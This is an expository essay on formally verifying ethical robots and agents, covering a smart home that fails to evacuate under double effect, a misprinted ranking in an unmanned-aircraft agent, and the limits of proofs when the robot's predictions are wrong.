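A proof about the code can close this gap. The engineer states a *loop invariant*, a claim that must hold on every pass through the program's loop. Here, the invariant would be that the option kept so far is at least as good as every option already examined. Proof software checks that each pass preserves the claim, whatever the length of the list. The comparison in the Formal Raising program is only about twenty lines of C, so it would be a good place to start. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the program with five examples but do not report a proof of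 the code.

Such a proof would establish little about the rest of the agent. The aircraft agent also has to notice that a plan has failed, remember that it tried it, and request more plans from the planner. If it forgot which plans it had tried, it could keep turning left while the intruder matched every turn, even though each choice was the best on its list. Model checking is well suited to finding such mistakes, which show up only over a whole run.

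Model checking used to have a greater cost advantage over proof. Specialists took a long time to write proofs about code, whereas a model checker runs automatically once somebody has written the property and the verification environment. By 2026, AI systems can write long proofs that software such as Lean checks step by step. Engineers do not have to trust the AI system, because the checker will reject a faulty proof. Writing a proof for a selection loop this small should no longer be very expensive.

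Most of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model could translate policy documents into formal properties, which human experts would then approve. Those experts would need to notice, for instance, that the four properties of the aircraft agent allow a needless emergency landing. The code must also be written in a language with an exact mathematical definition, which the NAO's Python lacks. Once the properties are approved and the code is in such a language, it makes sense to prove the selection step once for lists of any length and to model check the rest of the agent with two or three options.

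## What if the rules themselves are wrong?

A proof that a program follows its rules does not protect against bad rules. One common safeguard is to ask *stakeholders*, the people with an interest in how the machine behaves, to approve the rules. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher argue that this approval does not make a system correct by construction or remove the need for further verification, even though a ranking of harms is short enough for stakeholders to read. Their evidence is a mistake they made in a program for a smart home.

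### The house that would not evacuate

The program, Juno, is a new version of HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), rebuilt inside MCAPL so that AJPF can check it. Someone writes down the facts, the scores and the links between causes and effects, then chooses an ethical theory for Juno to apply. Here it was the *principle of double effect*, which is rooted in Catholic theology and deals with actions that have both good and bad effects. Roughly, it allows people to cause some harm as a side effect of doing good, but not to aim at the harm or use it as a means.

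The house is on fire and it is dark. Juno can turn on the lights, tell everyone to evacuate, do both or do neither. It has four common-sense rules about what causes what:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the house tells them to and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

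Safety scores 10, and having the lights on scores −1 because they use power, so doing both totals 9. Turning on the lights alone totals −1. The other two options total 0 because nobody can find the way out in the dark. A resident who read all this would probably approve it.

But under double effect, a high total is only one of five conditions an action must meet. The table applies them to turning on the lights and evacuating, counting any effect without a listed score as 0. The last column shows the results after a later repair, which moves the negative score from the lights to the electricity they use.

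| Condition | Cost on the lights | Cost on the electricity |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself is not bad | Met | Met |
| No intended effect is bad | Fails: "lights on" is intended and scores −1 | Met |
| At least one intended effect is good | Fails: "lights on" scores −1 and "people leave" scores 0 | Fails: both score 0 |
| No bad effect is a means to a good one | Fails: "lights on" leads to safety | Met |
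| The total is positive | Met: 10 − 1 = 9 | Met: 10 − 1 = 9 |

Dennis and Fisher blame the condition about means. In Juno, one effect counts as a cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Without the lights, people could not see to leave, so they would not be safe. This makes the lights a means to safety, and a bad one because the electricity they use scores −1. The condition therefore rules out saving everyone in the house.

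The other three options are also forbidden, because none has a positive total. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues explain in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* that Juno does nothing when it finds no permissible action.

The developers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on and assigning the −1 to that effect. If the lights could stay on without electricity, everyone would still get out, so electricity use is now a side effect of the rescue and no longer a means to it.

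The example as printed also needs safety listed as an intended effect of evacuating, because neither of its current intended effects has a positive score. The printed model is simplified, so the full version may already include this. But the omission is easy to make. In their work on Juno, Dennis and colleagues found that users had trouble specifying the goals of each action, and the researchers had the program infer them from a general list instead.

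The two models describe the same house, fire and total of 9. Whether people get out depends on which line of the file contains the −1, and a stakeholder would have no reason to prefer one line to the other. Dennis and Fisher admit that they themselves had not fully understood the conditions. Dennis's 2023 slides create another problem by giving leaving the house a score of −1. Because leaving is also a means to safety, the house could not evacuate anyone even at noon, unless the program cancels that score during a fire, as the 2021 version does.

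The repair also weakens the principle. In one variant of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a bystander into its path. Double effect is supposed to forbid the push because the push uses harm to the bystander as a means. But a modeller could attach the bad score to the bystander's death and treat the death as a further effect of the collision. The collision stops the trolley whether or not the bystander dies, so the death becomes a side effect, and Juno would permit the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Anyone who repairs the smart home by moving a bad score needs a reason to reject the same move here, and the formal conditions do not provide one.

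### Two kinds of property

Dennis and Fisher conclude that approved rules still need checking, and they divide the properties to check into two categories. Checking an *implementation property* means checking that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, often by showing that it always picks the least unethical option according to that theory. Checking a *scenario property* tests the rules themselves, by describing a situation in which people agree on the right answer and checking that the program gives it. Dennis and Fisher compare the first kind of check to verification and the second to validation.

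The proofs described so far divide as follows:

| Proof | Kind of property |
|---|---|
| Consequence engine: never selects a fall if another action avoids one | Implementation |
| Consequence engine on the grid: nobody falls in if the robot has seen the danger and has a safe path | Scenario |
| NAO: adopts tasks in the order of Asimov's laws | Implementation |
| Aircraft and intruder: no untried plan avoids violations as serious as the chosen plan's | Implementation |

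Every proof that a robot always chooses the least harmful action therefore establishes an implementation property. Dennis and Fisher state that the proof for the NAO did not check whether the robot's preferences matched those of stakeholders. The robot whose scores for a collision and a fall were swapped would pass an implementation check but fail a scenario property such as "if stepping in would keep the person out of the hole, and nothing else would, the robot steps in".

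The team ran both kinds of check on the aircraft agent. In a version of the low-fuel scenario where the possible landing sites include an empty field, they varied which sites were available and verified that the aircraft lands on a public road only if there is no empty field. According to Dennis's slides, they also checked the agent with anonymous plans and every combination of violated concerns. This second check verifies an implementation property, because anonymous plans have no agreed right answer apart from the ranking.

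For the smart home, Dennis and colleagues wrote a scenario property about fires:

□( B(fire) → ◇ D(evacuate) )

Here D(evacuate) means that the agent has tried to evacuate the house. AJPF proved the property for two versions of Juno, across every combination and sequence of circumstances in the model, such as night falling or the children becoming noisy. One version is utilitarian and picks the action with the highest total. The other first follows Immanuel Kant's rule against using people merely as a means to an end, then picks the action with the highest total from those the rule allows.

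Checking the same property would have exposed the flaw in the double-effect version. Once safety is among the intended effects, that house evacuates in daylight, when it doesn't need the lights. A developer testing it at noon would have missed the flaw, but a search that includes darkness finds a fire at night as a counterexample.

The fire property still has a gap, because it requires only an attempt to evacuate. A house that sounded the alarm but left the lights off would satisfy it, even though nobody could see to leave. Whoever writes a scenario property can overlook the lights as easily as whoever writes the rules. Writing both is still worthwhile, because a mistake then goes undetected only if both descriptions of what the house should do allow it.

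Scenario properties also need an agreed answer, and sometimes there isn't one. Suppose noisy children would quieten down if the house switched on their games console. The utilitarian version of Juno switches it on whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian version does so only for the presents, because then the children benefit from the parent's goal and are not merely a means to it. No proof can settle which version is right. But people who disagree about the console can still agree on what Juno should do in the fire, and a scenario property can be used to check that both versions do it.

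### An aircraft with its ranks reversed

Rules can also go wrong when the program doesn't match the designers' description. In their 2013 paper on the unmanned aircraft, Dennis and colleagues describe a case where the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three routes, and the worse a violation is, the higher its rank.

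| Route | What it puts at risk | Ranks in the text | Ranks in the printed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, runway lights | 1 and 2 | 4 and 3 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, member of staff | 1 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| Continue | Manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

The paper's text gives damage to the aircraft itself rank 1, airport hardware 2, people 3 and a manned aircraft 4. The printed code reverses these ranks. The agent prefers the plan whose worst violations are the least serious, so with the ranks in the text it turns left. With the ranks in the code, it continues towards the manned aircraft. Its second choice would be to turn right, towards the member of staff, and its last would be to turn left.

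This agent would still satisfy the property "if the chosen plan violates a concern, every other plan violates one at least as serious", as long as the agent's own ranking defines "serious". Continuing violates a concern of rank 1, and both alternatives violate a concern of rank 4.

The reversal is probably a mistake in the printed listing. In the text, the agent turns left, as it does in Dennis's slides ten years later. The ranks are in the correct order in the code for the encounter with the intruder, the only model-checked scenario reported in the 2013 paper. There is no sign that the reversed ranks affected any result.

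AJPF could have caught the mistake, depending on how the team wrote the property. For the intruder, they took each concern and listed by hand those at least as serious. If they had done the same here, working from the text, one property would have been that the agent risks hitting the manned aircraft only if every other plan does too. Turning left does not risk hitting it, so AJPF would have returned a counterexample. If software had instead generated the lists from the ranks in the program, the property would have contained the same reversal and the proof would have succeeded. Even an implementation property is more useful when somebody writes out the ranking separately instead of copying it from the code.

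The paper also contains a smaller inconsistency. The team's general policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to other property, but the rankings for two scenarios reverse this. In the brake failure, damage to the aircraft is ranked least serious, below damage to the runway lights, and in the low-fuel scenario it ranks below damage to objects on the ground. There may be good reasons for this, since other pilots rely on runway lights. The reversal doesn't change the choice in the brake failure, where turning left is best under either order. But the team describes the ranking for each phase of flight as a refinement of the general policy, and the paper reports no check that the two are consistent.

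### Who decides the order of harms?

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) names three possible sources of a machine's ethical requirements. Regulators and standards bodies can set overall limits, designers can add stricter rules, and users can enter their own preferences within those limits. BS 8611, the British standard for the ethical design of robots, identifies issues designers should consider but does not prescribe answers.

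Charisi and colleagues report that Germany's transport ministry planned a policy for self-driving cars in which "property damage takes always precedence over personal injury". This surely means that a car should damage property rather than injure a person. A programmer who took "precedence" to mean greater importance would build a car that does the opposite, the same kind of reversal as in the aircraft's printed code. A scenario property stating that if a car must hit either a fence or a pedestrian, it hits the fence, would remove the ambiguity.

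Each source of rules also leaves somebody out. Charisi and colleagues warn of "cultural imperialism", because a machine sold abroad applies its makers' ethics there. In an ethics statement on Juno, Dennis and colleagues ask who takes part in consultations about a system's values and, "more importantly", who is excluded. For example, a household might agree on how much privacy its robot should respect without asking the visitors whom the robot records. Dennis and colleagues also ask when society's values should override those of an individual stakeholder.

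Even when everyone agrees, a strict priority ordering may be unable to express their view. Suppose a resident would accept a camera in the bathroom if it greatly reduced the risk of a fatal fall, but not if it reduced the risk only slightly. If safety ranks above privacy, the robot turns on the camera for any reduction, however small, and if privacy ranks above safety, it never does. The designer could divide safety into large and small risks and place privacy between them, but would then have to decide where a large risk begins, which is as much an ethical decision as the order.

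GenEth, a system by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, handles such cases more directly. Dennis and Fisher explain in their 2018 survey that GenEth compares two options by how much they differ on each concern, using a principle it has learned from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. A large gain in safety can outweigh a moderate loss of privacy even if a slight gain might not. GenEth can still justify its choice by stating how the options compared. Dennis and Fisher are more wary of general methods for optimising several goals at once, because these make a system harder to inspect and verify.

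The main reply to worries about who writes the rules is that other people can inspect them. Dennis and Fisher argue that people may put up with a satnav that picks a strange route without explanation, but are less likely to accept a machine that violates their privacy and cannot explain why. Charisi and colleagues imagine writing a robot's ethical rules in a standard, readable format, so that regulators could check them before approving the robot and lawyers could examine them after an accident. They also point out that someone still has to make moral choices when a system learns its ethics from data. Whoever decides which features of the data the system uses, such as consequences or motives, has partly chosen a moral theory.

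The smart home example shows the limits of this reply. Its rules were few and explicit, but the people who wrote them read them without noticing that the house would not evacuate in a fire. After it failed to evacuate, they could trace the failure to a single score and discuss what to change it to. Likewise, anyone with a copy of the 2013 paper can find the reversed ranks by comparing two short lists. Inspection is most useful once a wrong answer has been found, and scenario checks are a good way to expose one before an accident happens. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* notes that a HERA-style agent cannot revise its model of causes and effects when circumstances change, so a person has to make the correction.

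### Rules that are wrong on purpose

So far the wrong rules have been mistakes, but a builder could also choose them deliberately. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how much work this would take. They used two NAO robots and a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One NAO acted as the player and walked to one of two buttons on the floor without being told which was correct. The other had the answer, predicted where the player was heading and could point to a button. As designed, it pointed to the correct button only when the player was heading for the wrong one.

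Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of code that determines how desirable each outcome is. One change made the robot ignore the player and take the reward for itself. Another made it point players who were heading for the correct button towards the wrong one, so that they lost even though the robot gained nothing. Vanderelst and Winfield did not change the software that generated the options and predicted their results.

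An implementation property would hold for all three versions, because each one picks the action that is best by its own scores. Checking a scenario property could distinguish the original from the other two. One such property is that the robot points to the correct button whenever the player heads for the wrong one. But a builder who wants a harmful robot has no reason to check that property, so somebody else would have to require the check.

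Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical safeguard: a robot must confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and call for regulation backed by law. They think that without such laws, work on ethical robots will increase the risk of misuse.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that this design is very easy to subvert. The stand-in for the player was programmed to follow any suggestion, so the trials provide little evidence of how easily a robot could mislead people. They also don't show that research on ethics adds much to the danger, since a malicious builder could develop the same prediction software without that research.

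Dennis and colleagues accept that their methods for Juno could encode unethical behaviour equally well. They argue that clear, readable rules at least make a deliberately harmful system harder to develop and deploy in a society that examines those rules. For this to work, a regulator would need to check the rules in the robots people use, and again after every update, since changing one line is enough to invalidate the approval.

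## What is left of the guarantee when the predictions are wrong?

Suppose a regulator has approved a robot's rules and confirmed that nobody has changed them since. The rules still work on predictions, and the proofs treat those predictions as inputs. With that condition spelled out, the guarantee reads:

*Whatever predictions the program receives, it chooses an action that ranks no worse, on those predictions, than any other action on offer.*

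In symbols, let p(a) be the predicted outcome of action *a*, and let *c* be the action that the program chooses. Then for every p, and for every action *a* on offer:

p(c) is at least as good as p(a)

Now let w(a) be what would really happen if the robot took action *a*. The theorem does not mention w, so it stays true even when every prediction is false. In this invented case, the robot near the hole has a hopeless simulator:

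| Robot's action | Prediction | Predicted score | What would really happen | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | The person walks past the hole | 0 | The person falls in | 10 |
| Step in | The robot and the person collide | 4 | The person stops in time | 0 |

The theorem still holds when a wrong prediction leads the robot to carry on and the person falls. AJPF routinely checks cases with wrong predictions. When it checked the 2015 consequence engine in isolation, it went through 65,536 combinations of predicted outcomes. In any given situation, at most one of those combinations matches what would really happen, so almost all the cases the proof covers involve false predictions.

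If the simulator's predictions were accurate, the theorem would apply to what actually happens. But the robot can still make the right choice with inaccurate predictions, as long as they rank the outcomes correctly by harm. For example, the simulator might predict a bruise from a collision and a broken leg from a fall, when the collision would actually break a leg and the fall would be fatal. Both predictions are wrong, but the robot correctly chooses the collision. When the predicted order is reversed, as in the table, the verified program picks the more harmful action every time, while a coin toss would pick it half the time.

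Fisher, Dennis and Webster's proof about the earthquake robot covered only the robot's beliefs. If they also assume that its sensors detect people accurately and its motors work, they can conclude that either the robot will find the person or the area really is empty. Other methods have to justify those assumptions.

### Five kinds of error

The NAO controller illustrates five ways in which such a premise can fail.

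The robot's sensing can be wrong. Four cameras track reflective markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second. A person who walked into the arena without a marker would be missing from the world model, so the robot would choose the best action without taking that person into account.

The simulation can also get motion or timing wrong. In one demonstration, the robot reached the person from the side because its predicted travel times were wrong. The real NAO sometimes falls over, which never happens in the simulation.

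Assumptions about people can fail even when the cameras and motors work perfectly. The robot extends a line in the direction a person is walking and assumes they are going to the object nearest that line. If the arena contains two objects, the robot assumes that anyone walking is heading for one of them. It will needlessly block somebody who is walking to a door just behind the dangerous object. If somebody sets off towards the safe object but intends to turn towards the dangerous one, the robot will detect no danger until they turn.

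The fourth error is leaving a better option off the list. The simulated person stops half a metre from the robot, and the planner offers only points on the person's path. To stop someone 1.5 metres from object A, a robot on the path has to stand 1 metre from A. It could instead stand 0.4 metres to one side of the path, level with a point 1.2 metres from A. The person would stop in the same place, still half a metre from the robot (√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5), but the robot would be about 1.26 metres from A. This position is better under the robot's own rules, but the planner does not offer it. The theorem compares the chosen action only with others "on offer", so it does not rule out this error.

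Finally, harm can come after the simulation ends. The NAO scores the two robots' positions at the end of its simulation. After each interception, the stand-in stood still, so the NAO counted it as safe and walked off to its own goal. A real person might wait for the NAO to leave and then carry on towards object A. The NAO would notice within a second or so, but by then it might be too far away to get back in time.

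### How much error can the rules absorb?

Predictions are often only slightly wrong, and the NAO's rules tolerate small errors in predictions about the person. We derived the bound below from the rules that Bremner and colleagues published, but it does not appear in their paper.

For each task *t* on offer, let p(t) be the predicted distance between the person and the danger at the end, and let w(t) be the true distance if the robot kept to that task. Suppose that no prediction is out by more than *e*. Let θ be the threshold above which the robot treats all distances as equally good, and let *m* be the largest true distance that any task on offer would achieve. If the robot chooses task *c*, then:

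w(c) ≥ min(θ, m) − 2e

There are two cases.

1. *The prediction for c reaches the threshold, so p(c) ≥ θ.* The true distance is at most *e* shorter, so w(c) ≥ θ − e. This is better than the bound requires.
2. *The prediction for c falls short of the threshold, so p(c) < θ.* No other task can have a longer predicted distance, or the robot would have preferred it. Let *b* be the task that is really best for the person, so w(b) = m. Then p(c) ≥ p(b), and therefore w(c) ≥ p(c) − e ≥ p(b) − e ≥ w(b) − 2e = m − 2e.

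The error counts twice in the second case because the chosen task may be worse than predicted while a rejected one is better than predicted.

In most of the demonstrations, the threshold was 1.5 metres and the danger zone 1 metre, which left half a metre for errors in the simulation. If some task on offer would really keep the person 1.5 metres away, the bound puts them outside the danger zone as long as 1.5 − 2e ≥ 1, which means that no prediction is out by more than 25 centimetres. Half a metre of margin therefore covers only a quarter of a metre of error. With errors of 30 centimetres, this could happen:

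| Task | True distance | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept early | 1.50 m | 1.20 m |
| Intercept late | 0.91 m | 1.21 m |

The robot intercepts late, and the person ends up 9 centimetres inside the danger zone although a safe option was on the list.

The margin covers larger errors when at least one task would keep the person well outside the zone. If a task would actually keep the person 2 metres away, its predicted distance reaches the threshold even with an error of 50 centimetres, so the first case applies and the person stays out of the zone. If the best available task would leave the person only 1.2 metres away, the margin covers errors of only 10 centimetres.

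Bremner and colleagues have published their experimental data, but their paper does not give the size of the errors. The slow pace of the demonstrations helped. The stand-in walked at about 0.02 metres per second, so the robot could be 12.5 seconds late before the stand-in crossed the 25-centimetre margin. A person walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second would cross it in less than a fifth of a second, and the ethical layer re-evaluates its options only about once a second.

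Adding more options would help with the fourth error, but it makes the robot's prediction for the task it chooses less reliable. Suppose that five tasks would all leave the person equally far from danger, and that each predicted distance is wrong by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from 10 centimetres too short to 10 centimetres too long. The robot picks the task with the longest predicted distance, which is about 6.7 centimetres too long on average. With 30 tasks, the average rises to about 9.4 centimetres. The bound still holds, because it allows for the worst case, but a robot with a long list of tasks will more often predict that somebody is safe when they are not.

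The bound is worthless when a prediction is wrong by metres, which can happen if a person is unmarked or the robot has guessed their destination wrongly. It compares the chosen task only with others on the list, and only up to the end of the simulation. It also assumes that the robot keeps to its choice. A robot that keeps switching tasks may complete none of them, even if each decision satisfies the bound.

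The 2015 consequence engine has no comparable tolerance, because its outcomes are all-or-nothing. If the simulator misplaces somebody by a centimetre at the edge of the hole, their predicted score can change from 0 to 10.

### A centimetre can cost the robot

No such bound applies to the lower-ranked concerns. In the following example, also our own, the robot has no orders, and anything inside the danger zone will destroy it.

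| Task | Person's true distance | Person's predicted distance | Robot's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 m | 1.20 m | 2.00 m |
| 2 | 1.20 m | 1.21 m | 0.60 m |

The two tasks are equally good for the person. With perfect predictions, the robot would then consider its own safety and choose task 1. But the simulator has an error of one centimetre, which makes task 2 seem better for the person. The robot chooses task 2 and is destroyed without any benefit to the person.

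The robot can lose 1.4 metres of safety however small *e* is, even a millimetre, so no fixed multiple of *e* bounds the loss. This is because lower-ranked concerns count only when the higher-ranked ones tie, and any error can break a tie. An error can also make the robot disregard a person's order, since orders rank below that person's safety.

There is an exception when every available task would leave the person either more than *e* above the threshold or more than *e* below it, and at least one would leave them above it. The errors then cannot change which tasks count as safe for the person. The robot chooses among those tasks, and the argument from the two cases applies to the robot's own distance from danger.

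A designer could also change the rule so that the robot keeps every task whose predicted distance for the person, capped at the threshold, is within 2e of the best. The robot would then choose among those tasks by the next concern. Two tasks that really tie can differ by at most 2e in their predictions, so the robot would never drop a task that is truly best for the person. In the example, it would keep both tasks and choose the first. The robot would always have at least one task to choose, because the task with the best prediction is always kept.

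The new rule weakens the guarantee for the person, who could now lose up to 4e instead of 2e. The NAO's half metre would cover errors of only 12.5 centimetres. A designer who follows Asimov's ranking strictly should reject the rule because it exposes a person to slightly more risk to spare a machine, though someone who has to pay for the robots may disagree.

### Fetzer's argument

Computer scientists argued about whether proofs can guarantee what machines do long before anyone verified an ethical robot. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer claimed that the idea of program verification rests on an equivocation between algorithms and running programs. He argued that deduction can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but cannot by itself establish what physical events a running program will cause. He concluded that a completely reliable method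 for guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

The article caused an uproar. The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), recounts the dispute and sets out Fetzer's argument in a summary by three of his critics, William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young:

1. Program verification aims to guarantee how a program will perform.
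2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but not for programs, which a machine can.
3. People therefore gain little, and may lose a lot, by pursuing guarantees that they cannot have.

Fetzer accepted the summary, provided that the first step describes what supporters of verification believe. Many supporters denied believing this. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published him, complained that he wrongly took the purpose of verification to be an absolute guarantee. Bevier, Smith and Young said the aim was to make highly accurate predictions. They also argued that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and that anyone who rejects such descriptions must also reject physics.

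Barwise sides mostly with the critics. He argues that verification is applied mathematics, and that a theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits. He calls the failure to distinguish a model from what it models the "Fallacy of Identification". Models of computers fit unusually well, so a proof that a program is correct deserves considerable trust. But a complete system also includes its surroundings and its users, and Barwise thinks users are much harder to model than the solar system.

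In his article, Barwise quoted a famous claim by C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, that people can in principle work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise had mistakenly left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them. Fetzer is right if it means the physical surroundings. If it means a model, as it does in AJPF's verification environment, the proof is possible but only as useful as the model is accurate.

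Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make the ethical robots' behaviour certain, but the uncertainty comes mainly from predicting what people will do, not from the computer running the program. A NAO's computer will almost always execute an "if" statement correctly. A person is much less likely to walk in a straight line to one of two objects and stop half a metre from a robot.

The proofs still have some value. Paulson (2025) observes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that people who verify a security system usually assume that nobody can break its encryption. He says that every such assumption needs attention, though not necessarily a formal proof. That is a fair standard, but the NAO's assumptions do not yet meet it. Cryptographers spend years attacking an encryption method before others rely on it, whereas the stand-in stopped half a metre from the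 robot because the experimenters had programmed it to.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) had already traced the problem to the model. His main example is from October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, mistakenly reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argues that a proof of the program would probably not have exposed the flaw, because the specification would have come from the same model as the program. He wants computer scientists to call the agreement between program and specification "relative consistency" instead of correctness. Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe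 requirements", which would mean that a proof about the code rules out one of the rarer causes.

Smith adds that simulations have the same weakness, since a simulation is built from the model and cannot test whether the model fits the world. A robot with a consequence engine therefore cannot learn whether people give way to robots, however many actions it simulates. It could learn that only by acting and watching what happens, as the Bristol team did when its e-pucks rescued far fewer stand-ins than PRISM's figures for the grid would suggest. The NAO keeps correcting its target as it walks, but it updates only the positions in its world model, so it keeps predicting that people will walk in straight lines even when they repeatedly don't.

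### Acting for the right reasons

Fisher, Dennis and Webster agree with Fetzer that no model of the real world will ever be exact, but they conclude that verification should cover the agent's choices and leave out their effects. In slides for a 2015 talk, Fisher describes the target of verification as what the system tries to do and why it decided to try. Bremner and colleagues apply the same idea to the NAO robot. They write that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but that it is possible to show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

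The 2013 article expresses this as a rule about intentions, here in the notation of the earlier examples, with I(r, φ) meaning that robot r is pursuing goal φ:

B(r, φ → ◊ bad) → ¬I(r, φ)

If the robot believes that achieving a goal will eventually lead to something bad, it does not pursue that goal. A robot with only bad options could satisfy this rule by pursuing no goal, which may be the worst choice. The ethical versions therefore require the robot to compare its options.

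Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend the approach partly by comparing robots with people. They say we consider people to have behaved safely if they considered all the information they had and competently made the safest decision they could. By this standard, a robot is "innocent" if it causes harm because its beliefs were inaccurate, but not if it knew of the danger and went ahead. They consider this the most important distinction to verify, since few safeguards would protect people from a robot that deliberately harmed them.

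Fetzer's argument barely touches this position, because it promises nothing about events outside the program. The reply is useful for several purposes.

The proof can still help find faults. After an accident, an investigator can use the NAO robot's data recorder to check whether the robot chose the best task according to the numbers it had. The proof implies that it did, so if it did not, the fault lies in the translation from Python, in code outside the proof or in the machine itself. If it did, the investigator can compare the predicted positions with the recorded ones. A large difference points to sensing, motion or assumptions about people. If the predictions were good, the remaining possible causes are a missing option, harm that occurred after the period simulated, and the rules. Anyone the cameras failed to detect would also be missing from the recording, so the investigator would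 need other evidence. Verification can also reveal faults before anyone gets hurt. Fisher, Dennis and Webster failed to prove that a satellite would always get back to its planned path, but their attempts exposed several bugs, including one that could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

The approach also helps with certification, in which a developer presents evidence of safety to an authority. According to Fisher, Dennis and Webster, regulators certifying an aircraft usually assume that the pilot, given the right information and capabilities, will act to keep it safe. Regulators can inspect a program's intentions, which they cannot do with a pilot's. But authorities also test a pilot's eyesight, knowledge and skill before issuing a licence, and a proof about a robot's intentions does not test its perception or judgement.

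Fisher, Dennis and Webster separate the question of whether a system chooses correctly given its beliefs from the question of how accurate those beliefs are. Their article deals with the first. Dennis and Fisher later proposed a design with the same separation, in which an "ethical arbiter" makes the choice and other components supply the evidence about safety, privacy and so on. Engineers could verify the arbiter independently of those components. The components will need different kinds of test because, as Dennis and Fisher point out, simulation can predict a collision but cannot help judge a risk to somebody's free will.

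For a person walking towards a hole, the accuracy of the robot's predictions matters at least as much as the proof about its decisions. Suppose two care homes buy robots with the same verified decision module. One robot's simulator is based on how the residents actually walk, while the other's still uses the straight-line model from the laboratory. The proof is equally valid for both robots, and each chooses correctly given its predictions. But the proof doesn't limit how often residents are injured, so they would be right to prefer the robot with the more realistic simulator.

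Fisher, Dennis and Webster suggest adding probability as a next step, so that they could verify that an agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely to end badly than the alternatives. The robot could then account for uncertainty, for instance about whether a person will turn aside. The probabilities would still be the robot's own estimates, and it could be highly confident in a wrong prediction.

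### When trusting the model is the fault

People do not always excuse harm that follows from a sincere mistake. A driver who steers perfectly by what they can see through a filthy windscreen is still to blame for a crash, because they should have cleaned the windscreen. Smith makes a related point about soldiers, who can face a court martial for blindly following orders that violate basic moral principles. He argues that instructions always rest on assumptions that sometimes fail, and that we rely on people's judgement to notice when they do.

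By this standard, it is doubtful that the NAO is blameless. Fisher, Dennis and Webster's test requires an agent to take account of all the information it has. The NAO's recorder stores where the robot predicted people would go and where they went, so the robot has evidence that its predictions are poor. But its decision module never uses this evidence, and compares the same five numbers for each task however accurate past predictions were.

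Responsibility for this falls on whoever chose the model and decided where to use it. It would be odd to blame the robot, and Bremner and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it is a full moral agent. The team acted reasonably in the laboratory, because they knew the simulation was crude, left a margin, replanned often, and put only another robot at risk. Somebody who used the same controller in a care home could not defend themselves by pointing to the proof, since the proof does not cover whether the model suits the residents.

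Designers can do something about part of this objection. Where a robot relies on an assumption about somebody's mind, it can sometimes ask. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home robot could check that a smoker knows the risks and, if so, leave them to smoke in peace. Designers can also give the agent a belief about its own reliability, and a rule for acting on it. The satellite offers a precedent. When the team allowed for thruster faults that it could not repair, they could no longer prove that it would get back to its path. They proved instead that it would eventually either believe itself to be on the path for good or have told ground control about a problem. The equivalent property for the NAO might be:

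□( B(robot, predictions_unreliable) → ◊ A(robot, call_for_help) )

AJPF could check this in the same way as the others. The robot would still need a reliable way to form that belief and someone close enough to answer the call.

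## Can the predictions be checked before or during operation?

A runtime monitor can give a robot some of the evidence it needs to conclude that its predictions have become unreliable. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) built one to accompany AJPF in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*. It reports events that the constrained environment used in verification excluded as impossible.

### One description for the proof and the monitor

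The team writes the assumptions once, in a notation that specifies which events may follow which. Software translates this text into a verification environment, which produces only the permitted inputs, and a monitor, which checks every event while the system runs. The proof and the monitor therefore use the same assumptions, provided that both translations are faithful, which the team has not yet proved.

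One assumption about the cruise control agent is that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. The monitor for this assumption has three states. Each cell of the table gives the next state after an event, or an alarm if the event breaks the assumption.

| Current state | Road becomes unsafe | Road becomes safe | Driver accelerates | Driver eases off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | **Alarm** | Unsafe |
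| Safe | Unsafe | Safe | Safe, accelerating | Safe |
| Safe, accelerating | **Alarm** | Safe, accelerating | Safe, accelerating | Safe |

To demonstrate the monitor, the team changed the agent so that it never overrides the driver. They wanted to prove that, once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking. This is true only under the assumption that the driver does not accelerate in unsafe situations, because a driver who keeps accelerating prevents the car from ever braking. The team then ran the agent in a motorway simulator and made the car crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions. The monitor logged an error at the moment of the unsafe acceleration but did nothing to prevent the crash.

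On a real road, the alarm in the bottom row would probably be the more common one. If another car cuts in while the driver is accelerating, the assumption fails even though the driver has done nothing reckless.

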